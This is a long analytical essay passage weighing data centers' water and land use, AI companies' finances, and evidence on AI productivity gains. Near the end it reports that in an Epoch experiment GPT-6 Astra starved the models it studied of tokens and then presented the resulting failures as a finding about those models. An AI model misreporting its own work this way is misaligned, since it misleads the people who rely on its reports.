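A June 2026 press release for a United Nations University study said that by 2030 "AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people", according to Water Online's *Rising Emissions, Depleting Water And Vanishing Land*. The study, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), makes a different claim.

The researchers start with a forecast that all the world's data centers will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. They multiply it by the world average for water consumed in generating electricity, which works out at about 9.9 liters per kilowatt-hour, and get 9.3 trillion liters. At 20 liters per person per day, which they take as the minimum domestic need, that would supply the 1.3 billion people of Sub-Saharan Africa for a year.

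The total therefore covers everything data centers do, including work unrelated to AI. For AI alone, Aczel and colleagues assume a 40% share and get 3.7 trillion liters, enough for about 500 million people. But they count only the water used to generate electricity, so water used for cooling and in chip factories would add to these figures.

The world average is probably too high for data centers. Nearly half of them are in the United States, one of four places where, according to the study, water use per kilowatt-hour is 43% to 66% below that average. If half of the 945 terawatt-hours were generated there and the rest used water at the world average rate, the total would be 6.2 to 7.3 trillion liters.

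Twenty liters a day is also a bare minimum. At Masley's figure for Americans' water use, which includes the water used to produce their food, 9.3 trillion liters would supply 16 million people for a year. The arithmetic in both comparisons is right, but neither means that anyone would go without water, because most of it would evaporate far from those people.

The study's land figures follow the same method. Generating electricity for all data centers in 2030 would require over 14,500 square kilometers of land for power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction. That is roughly twice the Jakarta metropolitan area and about 0.01% of the world's land. AI's share would be 5,744 square kilometers.

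Cutting carbon emissions can increase water and land use. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon emissions by 72% on average, but takes over 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. A firm that buys low-carbon power may therefore be adding to the strain on a river.

### Is the worry exaggerated?

US data centers consumed about 228 billion gallons of water in 2023 (a gallon is 3.8 liters). Of this, 17 billion went to cooling and 211 billion to power generation, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water used*. The table compares this with other uses. Its figures for corn, golf and all electricity are calculated from Masley's ratios.

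| US water consumption | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|
| All uses | 48,000 |
| Irrigated corn | About 5,500 |
| All electricity generation | About 4,700 |
| Golf courses | 600–700 |
| Electricity for data centers, 2023 | 211 |
| Cooling in data centers, 2023 | 17 |
| Cooling in data centers, 2030 forecast | 60–110 |

The forecast comes from the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Comparisons with other industries are easy to get wrong. Masley compared data centers with steelmaking, then found that the steel figure in his source was probably for water withdrawn, most of which steelmakers return.

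Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C., uses such figures to argue that the problem is "fake". By his count, data centers and their power stations consume 0.2% of the country's fresh water. That seems too low, because it implies at most 91 billion gallons a year. If they consume 228 billion gallons, the share is nearly 0.5%, which is still small for an industry that supports almost everything people do online.

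He has also caught a serious error on the other side, in a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a planned data center near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population. Undark (2025) reports that a confusion of units had apparently inflated the figure by a factor of 1,000. Even divided by 1,000, her figure would mean that the data center could use about as much water as the local population.

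Masley's best argument is a comparison with other ways a dry region might use its water. Arizona's data centers were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County alone use 29 billion a year. He calculates that data centers there bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon as golf. A desert city that wants industry could reasonably prefer data centers.

### Local shortages and hot days

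National shares are a poor guide to data centers' effects where water is scarce. The West and Southwest have about 20% of US servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water footprint when each liter is weighted by local scarcity, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026). The Water Foundation finds that two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress.

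Timing matters at least as much as location. Han, Li and colleagues (*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026) note that a utility must build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Data centers evaporate most of their water on the hottest days, when people are also watering their lawns. Their peak daily use is often six times their average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for typical customers. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin has a requested peak of 700,000 gallons a day and average use of 23,000, a ratio above 30.

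Suppose a town uses 8 million gallons of water on an average day and 12 million on its hottest day. A new data center uses 0.2 million gallons on an average day and 1.2 million on that hottest day. It buys 2.4% of the town's water but increases the capacity the town needs by 10%. At $25 for each gallon of daily capacity, near the middle of the range that Han and colleagues' figures imply, the expansion costs $30 million. If the utility recovers this by charging every gallon equally, the data center pays about $0.7 million and everyone else pays $29.3 million. The amount paid by everyone else would be an external cost of the data center, and yearly totals of water use would not show it.

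Newton County, Georgia, shows why the two sides disagree. Masley notes that Meta's data center takes only about 2% of the county's water. He concedes that data centers seem to have contributed to higher water costs there, the only place where he has found this. But when another data center requested 6 million gallons a day, enough to exhaust the county's spare supply, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

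Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if their water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per unit fell by 10% a year, the range would be 227 to 604 million. Han and colleagues value the capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion without those savings, a small amount compared with the $700 billion that technology companies are expected to spend on US data centers in 2026.

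The firms can therefore afford to pay for upgrades, and some do. State laws often require large users to contribute. One company has promised up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana, and a developer in Wisconsin is paying over $100 million. Money helps less where there is no spare water source, because finding and developing a new one can take 20 years. Paying for pipes also wouldn't compensate neighboring areas for having less water available. In Virginia, a county recorded that a data center's expansion from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit supplies to neighboring areas and hold back their development.

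### Google in The Dalles

The Dalles, a dry Oregon town of about 16,000 people, probably gives a larger share of its water to data centers than any other American town. Google used 12% of the supply in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026) reports that Google used nearly 550 million gallons in 2025, almost 40% of the total.

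WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* gives 355 million gallons for 2021, while Google says it consumed almost 275 million. Google's figure is 77% of WaterWatch's, so it probably leaves out water that Google returned. Google adds that 275 million gallons was just over half of what a former smelter in the town pumped at its peak, which supports Masley's view that a data center is much like any other factory.

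Under a 2021 agreement, Google also transferred about $28.5 million of water infrastructure to The Dalles, as Ehrlich (2026) reports in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate*. This includes a system that stores winter water underground, which Google says provides over 100 million additional gallons a year.

The city now wants to enlarge its reservoir in a national forest. If it is doing so for Google, then Google is responsible for part of the cost and the damage to the forest. The mayor denies this and says the city would have expanded anyway. We don't know what residents would have paid for water if Google had never come, so we can't say the town is worse off as a host. Other towns are in a very different position. In Hillsboro, also in Oregon, data centers used 1.76% of the water in 2025 (City of Hillsboro, 2026).

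### Saving water can cost electricity

An operator can avoid evaporating water on site by using dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes, but they need more electricity. If the grid consumes 3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, running computers that use 100 kilowatt-hours consumes 300 liters, and each extra kilowatt-hour for cooling adds 3 liters.

| Cooling | Water on site | Total electricity | Water at power stations | Total water |
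|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 100 L | 110 kWh | 330 L | 430 L |
| Dry | 0 L | 120 kWh | 360 L | 360 L |

Dry cooling saves water overall in this example, and it moves the remaining use away from the town. On a grid that consumed more than 10 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, dry cooling would increase total water use.

Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues cite company figures suggesting that evaporative cooling can cut a site's electricity use by 25% to 35%, so a site that draws 100 megawatts with evaporative cooling might need 133 to 154 megawatts without it. The difference is greatest in summer, when the grid is already short of power, and the extra demand raises the capacity prices that other customers pay. Dry cooling therefore makes more sense in dry regions with spare power, and evaporative cooling in wet regions with strained grids.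 Google says its new data centers in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling.

Advertising about "closed-loop" cooling can obscure the choice between using water and using electricity to remove heat. The loop recirculates the liquid that cools the chips, but the building may still evaporate water to release the heat. One new data center in Indiana has a closed loop and has also reserved 8 million gallons of water a day for hot weather. Han and colleagues want operators to publish their peak water use and to switch between water and electricity depending on which system is under more strain.

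Sameer Shah, who teaches sustainability, thinks the focus on saving water is a mistake. In *Improving "water efficiency" of data centres is a red herring*, published in Water Alternatives in October 2026, he argues that efficient cooling may let companies build faster without addressing what people object to. Opponents also worry about inequality, health and AI's effects on their communities, and those arguments often begin with water. He cites a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that a modern data center uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant.

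Shah is probably right that such claims won't end the opposition, since someone who opposes AI altogether has no reason to welcome a dry-cooled data center. But he offers no evidence that efficiency speeds up construction, and public approval is a separate matter from physical harm. The choice of cooling could still determine whether a town with only a million gallons a day to spare has to build another treatment plant.

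## Do models cost the firms that build them more than they earn?

Critics who see the firms that build language models as hosts argue that the models use up profits from advertising at Google and Meta and from cloud computing at Amazon and Microsoft, and have not yet earned the money back. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, describes the five biggest technology firms as "writing checks their operations alone cannot cover". The latest results partly support this, but whether models are parasitic depends more on who bears a loss than on how big it is.

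### What the biggest firms spend

Capital expenditure is money that firms spend on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on it between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Free cash flow is the cash a firm's business brings in, minus the cash it pays for long-lived assets. The table's figures for free cash flow and for Microsoft's spending come from a Chinese report on the same results (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

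| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

In their latest quarter, the four firms together paid out $26 billion more than they took in. Over the latest twelve months, however, they took in $62 billion more than they paid out, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Ehsan's claim therefore holds for these firms' latest quarter but not for their latest year.

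Costs other than AI also reduced cash and profit. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the AI chips it now sells. Meta's operating profit fell by 37%, but it would have risen by about 11% without $9.9 billion of legal costs.

Cloud computing, one of the businesses that models supposedly drain, is growing quickly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, with an operating profit of $17.8 billion. Google's doubled to $30.7 billion, with a profit of $11.1 billion. Some of this revenue comes from AI developers spending investors' money, so it's weaker evidence of lasting demand than the same amount from banks or hospitals would be.

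### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them, so their accounts are a better guide to whether models earn more than they cost. Anthropic's figures come from its filing with the US securities regulator, and OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors.

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
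| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |

OpenAI's adjusted loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) explains that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Adding it gives the $13.5 billion in the table, which the Financial Times also reported, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). On the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. Its costs include research and the training of future models, so these losses don't show that it sells each answer at a loss.

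OpenAI needs a great deal of outside money. It is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had earlier forecast a total cash burn of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 (Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*). It has nevertheless cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, half its expected cash burn for 2027 (Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, 2026).

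Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The donation charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

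Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of how it accounts for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, a lender might provide $1 billion that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss although it has paid nothing. Anthropic recorded most of its loss this way because investors thought the company had become more valuable.

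Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, since its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. That result is partly due to renting, because other firms bought most of the machines. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's own capital expenditure was just $482 million in those six months. Anthropic now plans to buy more of its chips itself, so its free cash flow could worsen even if its business does well.

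The revenue figures aren't strictly comparable either. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and OpenAI may count $80.

### How long does a server last?

Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life, and call the yearly charge depreciation. A firm that spends $100 billion on servers records $20 billion a year in depreciation if it expects them to last five years, but about $33 billion if it expects three. If the servers bring in $40 billion a year and cost $10 billion a year to run, the firm reports a yearly profit of $10 billion on the five-year estimate and a loss of about $3 billion on the three-year one.

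| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Profit per year | Profit over the whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | −$3.3 billion | −$10 billion |

A firm that overestimates how long its servers will last can report profits for years before the loss appears. If it assumes six years, it reports $40 billion in total profit over the first three. If the servers are worthless by then, it must write off the remaining $50 billion, leaving the $10 billion loss in the bottom row.

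Alphabet generally assumes that its servers and networking equipment will last six years. This equipment accounted for about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. At that share, $200 billion of spending would include $130 billion of such equipment. Depreciation on it would be about $22 billion a year over six years, or $43 billion a year over three. The difference is about half of what Google's cloud business would earn in a year at its latest rate.

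Depreciation also lags behind spending while a firm is growing. If a firm buys $100 billion of servers one year and $200 billion the next, all with five-year lives, it pays $200 billion in the second year but records only $60 billion of depreciation. This is partly why Google's cloud business can report an operating margin of 36% while Alphabet as a whole runs short of cash.

It isn't clear how long AI chips will stay profitable. In the third quarter Anthropic paid much more for computing at short notice than under long contracts, which suggests that chips were scarce. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, a server that still works may no longer earn enough to justify its price.

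### Where the money comes from

Microsoft can still pay for its data centers with cash from its existing business. Some of its rivals are turning more heavily to lenders and investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). The credit-rating firm S&P Global expects six big spenders, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and recovery may not come until 2029.

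Leases let a firm use a data center without paying for its construction. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so it will invest about $8 billion and others will provide the remaining $33 billion. It will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised to spend $924 billion on future purchases and another $152 billion on leases that haven't begun and other obligations.

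Many commitments of this kind don't appear as debts on a balance sheet, although the firm has to pay them much as it would repay a loan. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

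Companies can also sell shares. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced the shares in its initial public offering at $83 each. The 980 million shares on offer were worth $81.3 billion at that price, with nearly all of the money for the company and the rest for existing shareholders.

Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and the memory maker Micron, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's stock. Several of them also supply its computing. Critics call this kind of arrangement circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its cash back, records a $7 billion profit and owns part of the developer. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips. But people who bought the chipmaker's shares because they saw the $10 billion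 in sales as a sign of outside demand may lose much more.

Circular financing by suppliers accounts for less of Anthropic's spending than critics often imply. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, and the suppliers' $26 billion would cover less than 3% of it. Most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors.

### Who loses if revenue disappoints

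Shareholders lose first, since a company must pay its lenders and suppliers before them. Lenders lose if the company can't repay them. Suppliers may be left with half-finished data centers and unsold chips.

Anthropic's contracts show how this could happen. About 70% of a group of computing deals worth $630 billion can't be canceled, according to Tully, while customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. It has to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the twelve months from the end of September. If its revenue fell by 30%, to about $57 billion a year, it would be about $14 billion short of those payments, without counting salaries.

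Anthropic could survive losses of that size for some time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sales bring this to about $250 billion. Its shareholders would therefore absorb the first several years of these losses, though its payments may also rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments that the stated total excludes.

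OpenAI has less room for error. In July it told investors it planned to spend $856 billion on computing, up from about $600 billion in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A company that loses money every quarter needs investors to believe its forecasts, and a revision that large makes them harder to believe.

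### Nvidia's share

Much of the spending ends up with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On November 17, 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. About 93% of the revenue, or $108 billion, came from data centers. Nvidia's quarterly profit exceeded the $62 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had left over from a whole year, and was more than twice the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

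If model builders are losing money, the main beneficiary so far is Nvidia, which sells them chips. They buy the chips willingly, but at a high price, because they can't easily get them elsewhere. Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. Better chips from rivals would shift some of that profit back to the builders.

### Why AI shares fell

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

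*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters) attributes the November 5 fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Investors also feared that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for some data center developers and for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips.

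But investors still welcomed Microsoft's results, and two weeks after the sell-off Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. The sell-off looks more like doubt about which firms can pay for their plans than a judgment that models will never make money. Share prices are also a poor measure of a firm's losses, because they reflect guesses about profits many years away.

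### Does cheaper AI help the firms that build it?

The optimistic case is that revenue is growing fast and costs are falling even faster. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly three times. For each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

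Falling costs help a firm that builds models only if its prices fall more slowly or its customers buy much more. Suppose a firm sells 100 million tasks at $1 each and spends 60 cents on each, so it earns $40 million. Its cost per task then falls 13-fold, to about 4.6 cents.

| Price after the cost falls | Earnings per task | Tasks needed to earn $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 95.4 cents | 42 million |
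| 20 cents | 15.4 cents | 260 million |
| 6 cents | 1.4 cents | About 2.9 billion |

Competition pushes the price toward the bottom row because rivals' costs are falling too. A firm that spends billions on training the best model may have only a year or so before others can offer the same ability for a small fraction of the price. It then has to pay to train another model, while customers get most of the benefit of the lower cost.

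So far, sales have grown fast enough to make up for lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but it still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI cut prices aggressively and grew by almost half. Most customers also pay for newer models, which can do more and often use more computing per task, instead of buying last year's ability at this year's price.

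Cheaper AI also has a mixed effect on existing servers. Better software lets old chips do more work, which makes them more valuable if demand keeps up. But if the savings come from better chips, the old ones have to compete with them, and a six-year life begins to look optimistic. Meta expects its Muse models, which are expensive to run, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and profitable once their revenue has grown.

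### Are the investors hosts?

The models depend on investors' money, so they meet the test's first condition. They mostly fail the second, an unpaid cost, because investors get shares or interest in return and can sell if they think managers are wasting their money. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs buyers to more than 90 pages of risk factors in the prospectus. Shareholders who knowingly accept such risks and lose money are no more victims of a parasite than the owner of a failed restaurant is.

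Shareholders often have little say in how much a firm spends. According to the cover of the same filing, a company set up by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But buyers knew this when they paid for their shares, and the founders' control doesn't stop shareholders from selling.

Competition could still leave the builders worse off as a group even if every manager makes sensible decisions. Suppose two search companies each earn $50 billion a year. If one spends $30 billion on AI and the other doesn't, the spender attracts enough users to keep $55 billion after the expense, and its rival is left with $15 billion. If both spend, neither gains users and each keeps $20 billion. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and each ends up with $30 billion less than if neither had.

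This is the best version of the claim that models drain their builders, and it may describe part of what is happening in search. But it assumes that AI brings in no new revenue, yet the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all growing by 39% or more a year. It also leaves out what users gain from the spending, which the next section covers.

### Losses that could reach other people

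Taxpayers already bear some of the cost through subsidies. Good Jobs First, which tracks public support for companies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten US states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centers. A state loses revenue from a tax exemption only if the data center would have come anyway. Suppose a state gives ten data centers exemptions worth $10 million each, and each pays $4 million in other taxes. If five came because of the exemption, the state gains $20 million from them but loses $50 million on the other five. It comes out ahead only if at least eight came because of the exemption.

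A public rescue would be a much larger burden, but so far it is only a possibility. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But governments can change their minds in a crisis, especially if banks are at risk. The European Central Bank compares today's off-balance-sheet commitments with features of the dot-com and subprime bubbles, though it hasn't concluded that AI is in a bubble. If a government did rescue a developer or its lenders, taxpayers would pay for a risk they never agreed to take, and the charge of parasitism would be much stronger.

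Pension savers choose their exposure less deliberately than people who buy shares themselves. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, who chose to buy. Someone whose pension is in an index fund owns whatever the index contains. If a tenth of a $200,000 pension is in chip shares and they fall by a quarter, as they did this autumn, the saver loses $5,000.

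That saver probably gained more before the sell-off than they lost in it. The Nasdaq Composite was at about 11,500 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and at 24,187 on December 4, 2026, so it had more than doubled even after the sell-off. AI doesn't account for all of that rise, and people who started saving in October 2026 have seen only the fall. But most pension savers have profited from the AI boom so far.

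The evidence that building models makes credit more expensive is weaker. In principle, technology firms that borrow heavily compete for savings with home buyers and small businesses, and push up interest rates. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had $147 billion less spare cash over the past year than over the year before, so they have less to lend or return to shareholders, who might have invested it elsewhere. If these effects raised mortgage rates by a quarter of a percentage point, a family with a $300,000 variable-rate loan would pay about $750 more a year, but nobody has shown that they did. Government borrowing and inflation also affect interest rates, and higher rates benefit savers at borrowers' expense.

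Memory chips are the clearest case of crowding out. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, which manufacturers make in the same kinds of factories and from the same kinds of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Samsung had raised some memory prices by up to 60% since September because data centers were buying so much. A 32-gigabyte module rose from $149 to $239. A month later, Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

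A laptop buyer who never uses a chatbot therefore pays $90 more because of AI and gets nothing for it. This is still a market loss, since the money goes to memory makers and higher prices encourage them to build factories. While the shortage lasts, the loss falls on people who made no bet on AI. Some of the money also returns to the developers, since Micron is one of the suppliers that agreed to invest in Anthropic.

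## Do the firms and people who use models gain more than they pay?

The recipe writer in the first section lost advertising income to search summaries, but she still gained overall if her writing tool saved her enough time. Whether models are parasitic on their users, including other hosts who use them, therefore depends heavily on how much those users gain.

Because people can misjudge what a model does for them, researchers rely on controlled trials, surveys of firms and national statistics. Trials measure a single task well but don't show how people use the time the model saves. Surveys depend on managers who may be guessing. National statistics cover the whole economy, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from other changes.

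### What trials find

Most trials find a gain on average. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults solve a business problem and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant improved everybody's work and helped people with less education most. In a follow-up exercise without AI, differences in education still affected how well people did. Users may therefore lose much of the gain if they stop using the tool.

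Some users can lose even when users gain on average. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those with the model did better on average, but people who were poor at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit.

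At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer service agents with an AI assistant replied faster and got better ratings, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). But customers came back with the same problem just as often, and service got worse among some of the best agents, so speed and ratings alone would overstate the benefit.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a firm earns. It reports seven randomized experiments on a large international shopping site, with samples from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, while better search and product descriptions raised them by 2% to 3%. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. The chatbot did so well partly because shoppers without it had no live help.

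The four uses that worked brought in about $5 in extra sales per customer per year. If the retailer keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar, it earns 50 cents per customer per year before paying for the AI. Shoppers didn't return more products or give lower ratings, so there is no sign that the AI led them to make bad purchases. But some of the sales may have been taken from rivals, and Fang and colleagues warn that the gain could shrink once competitors adopt the same tools. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two consulted for it.

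### Do programmers work faster?

The best-known trial showing a loss comes from METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

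METR ran a second trial later that year with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take ten hours each. AI cuts five of them to four hours each and doesn't change the rest, so it saves 30 of 100 hours, or 30%. If the programmer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers measure a saving of only 6 hours in 60, or 10%.

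METR also had trouble finding people willing to do half their work without AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this harder. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. This reluctance could mean that AI saves them a lot of time, or that they have lost the habit of working without it. The second explanation would be closer to Brown and Brooks's account of phones.

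### Work that agents do alone

Agents can now finish some substantial tasks unaided. On November 18, OpenAI published estimates for its own researchers' work in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement.

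Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and they redo it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes c hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends an average of c + 3 × (1 − p) hours. Delegating saves time only if p is greater than c/3.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's time if checking takes 30 minutes | Researcher's time if checking takes an hour |
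|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours |

Firms also pay for the agents themselves. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that price, agents would have to raise the output of a researcher who costs $1 million a year by 60% to pay for themselves, though OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do.

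In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. This implies that six people with agents do as much as ten without, or 67% more each. That gain would be just enough to justify the list price, but the researchers may be wrong about it, as METR's programmers were about their own gains despite being confident.

Epoch AI applied a stricter test to its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

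Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count a score of 65% in an earlier round as a failure because the score is the share of requirements met, and a supervisor would reject or revise work that misses a third of them. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. An employee who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report.

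These tests measure whether a model can replace an employee, but an employee may still gain from a flawed draft. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Do most corporate projects earn nothing?

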